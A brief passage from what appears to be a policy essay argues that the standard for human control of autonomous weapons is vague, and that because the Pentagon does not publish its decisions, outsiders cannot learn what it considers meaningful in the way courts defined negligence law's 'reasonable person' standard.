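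The standard is also vague. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complains that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". DiNapoli regards the vagueness as a strength and compares the standard to the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law, which adapts to new technology. But courts defined the "reasonable person" standard through thousands of published decisions. The Pentagon does not publish its decisions on autonomous weapons, so outsiders would have no similar way to learn what it considers meaningful.
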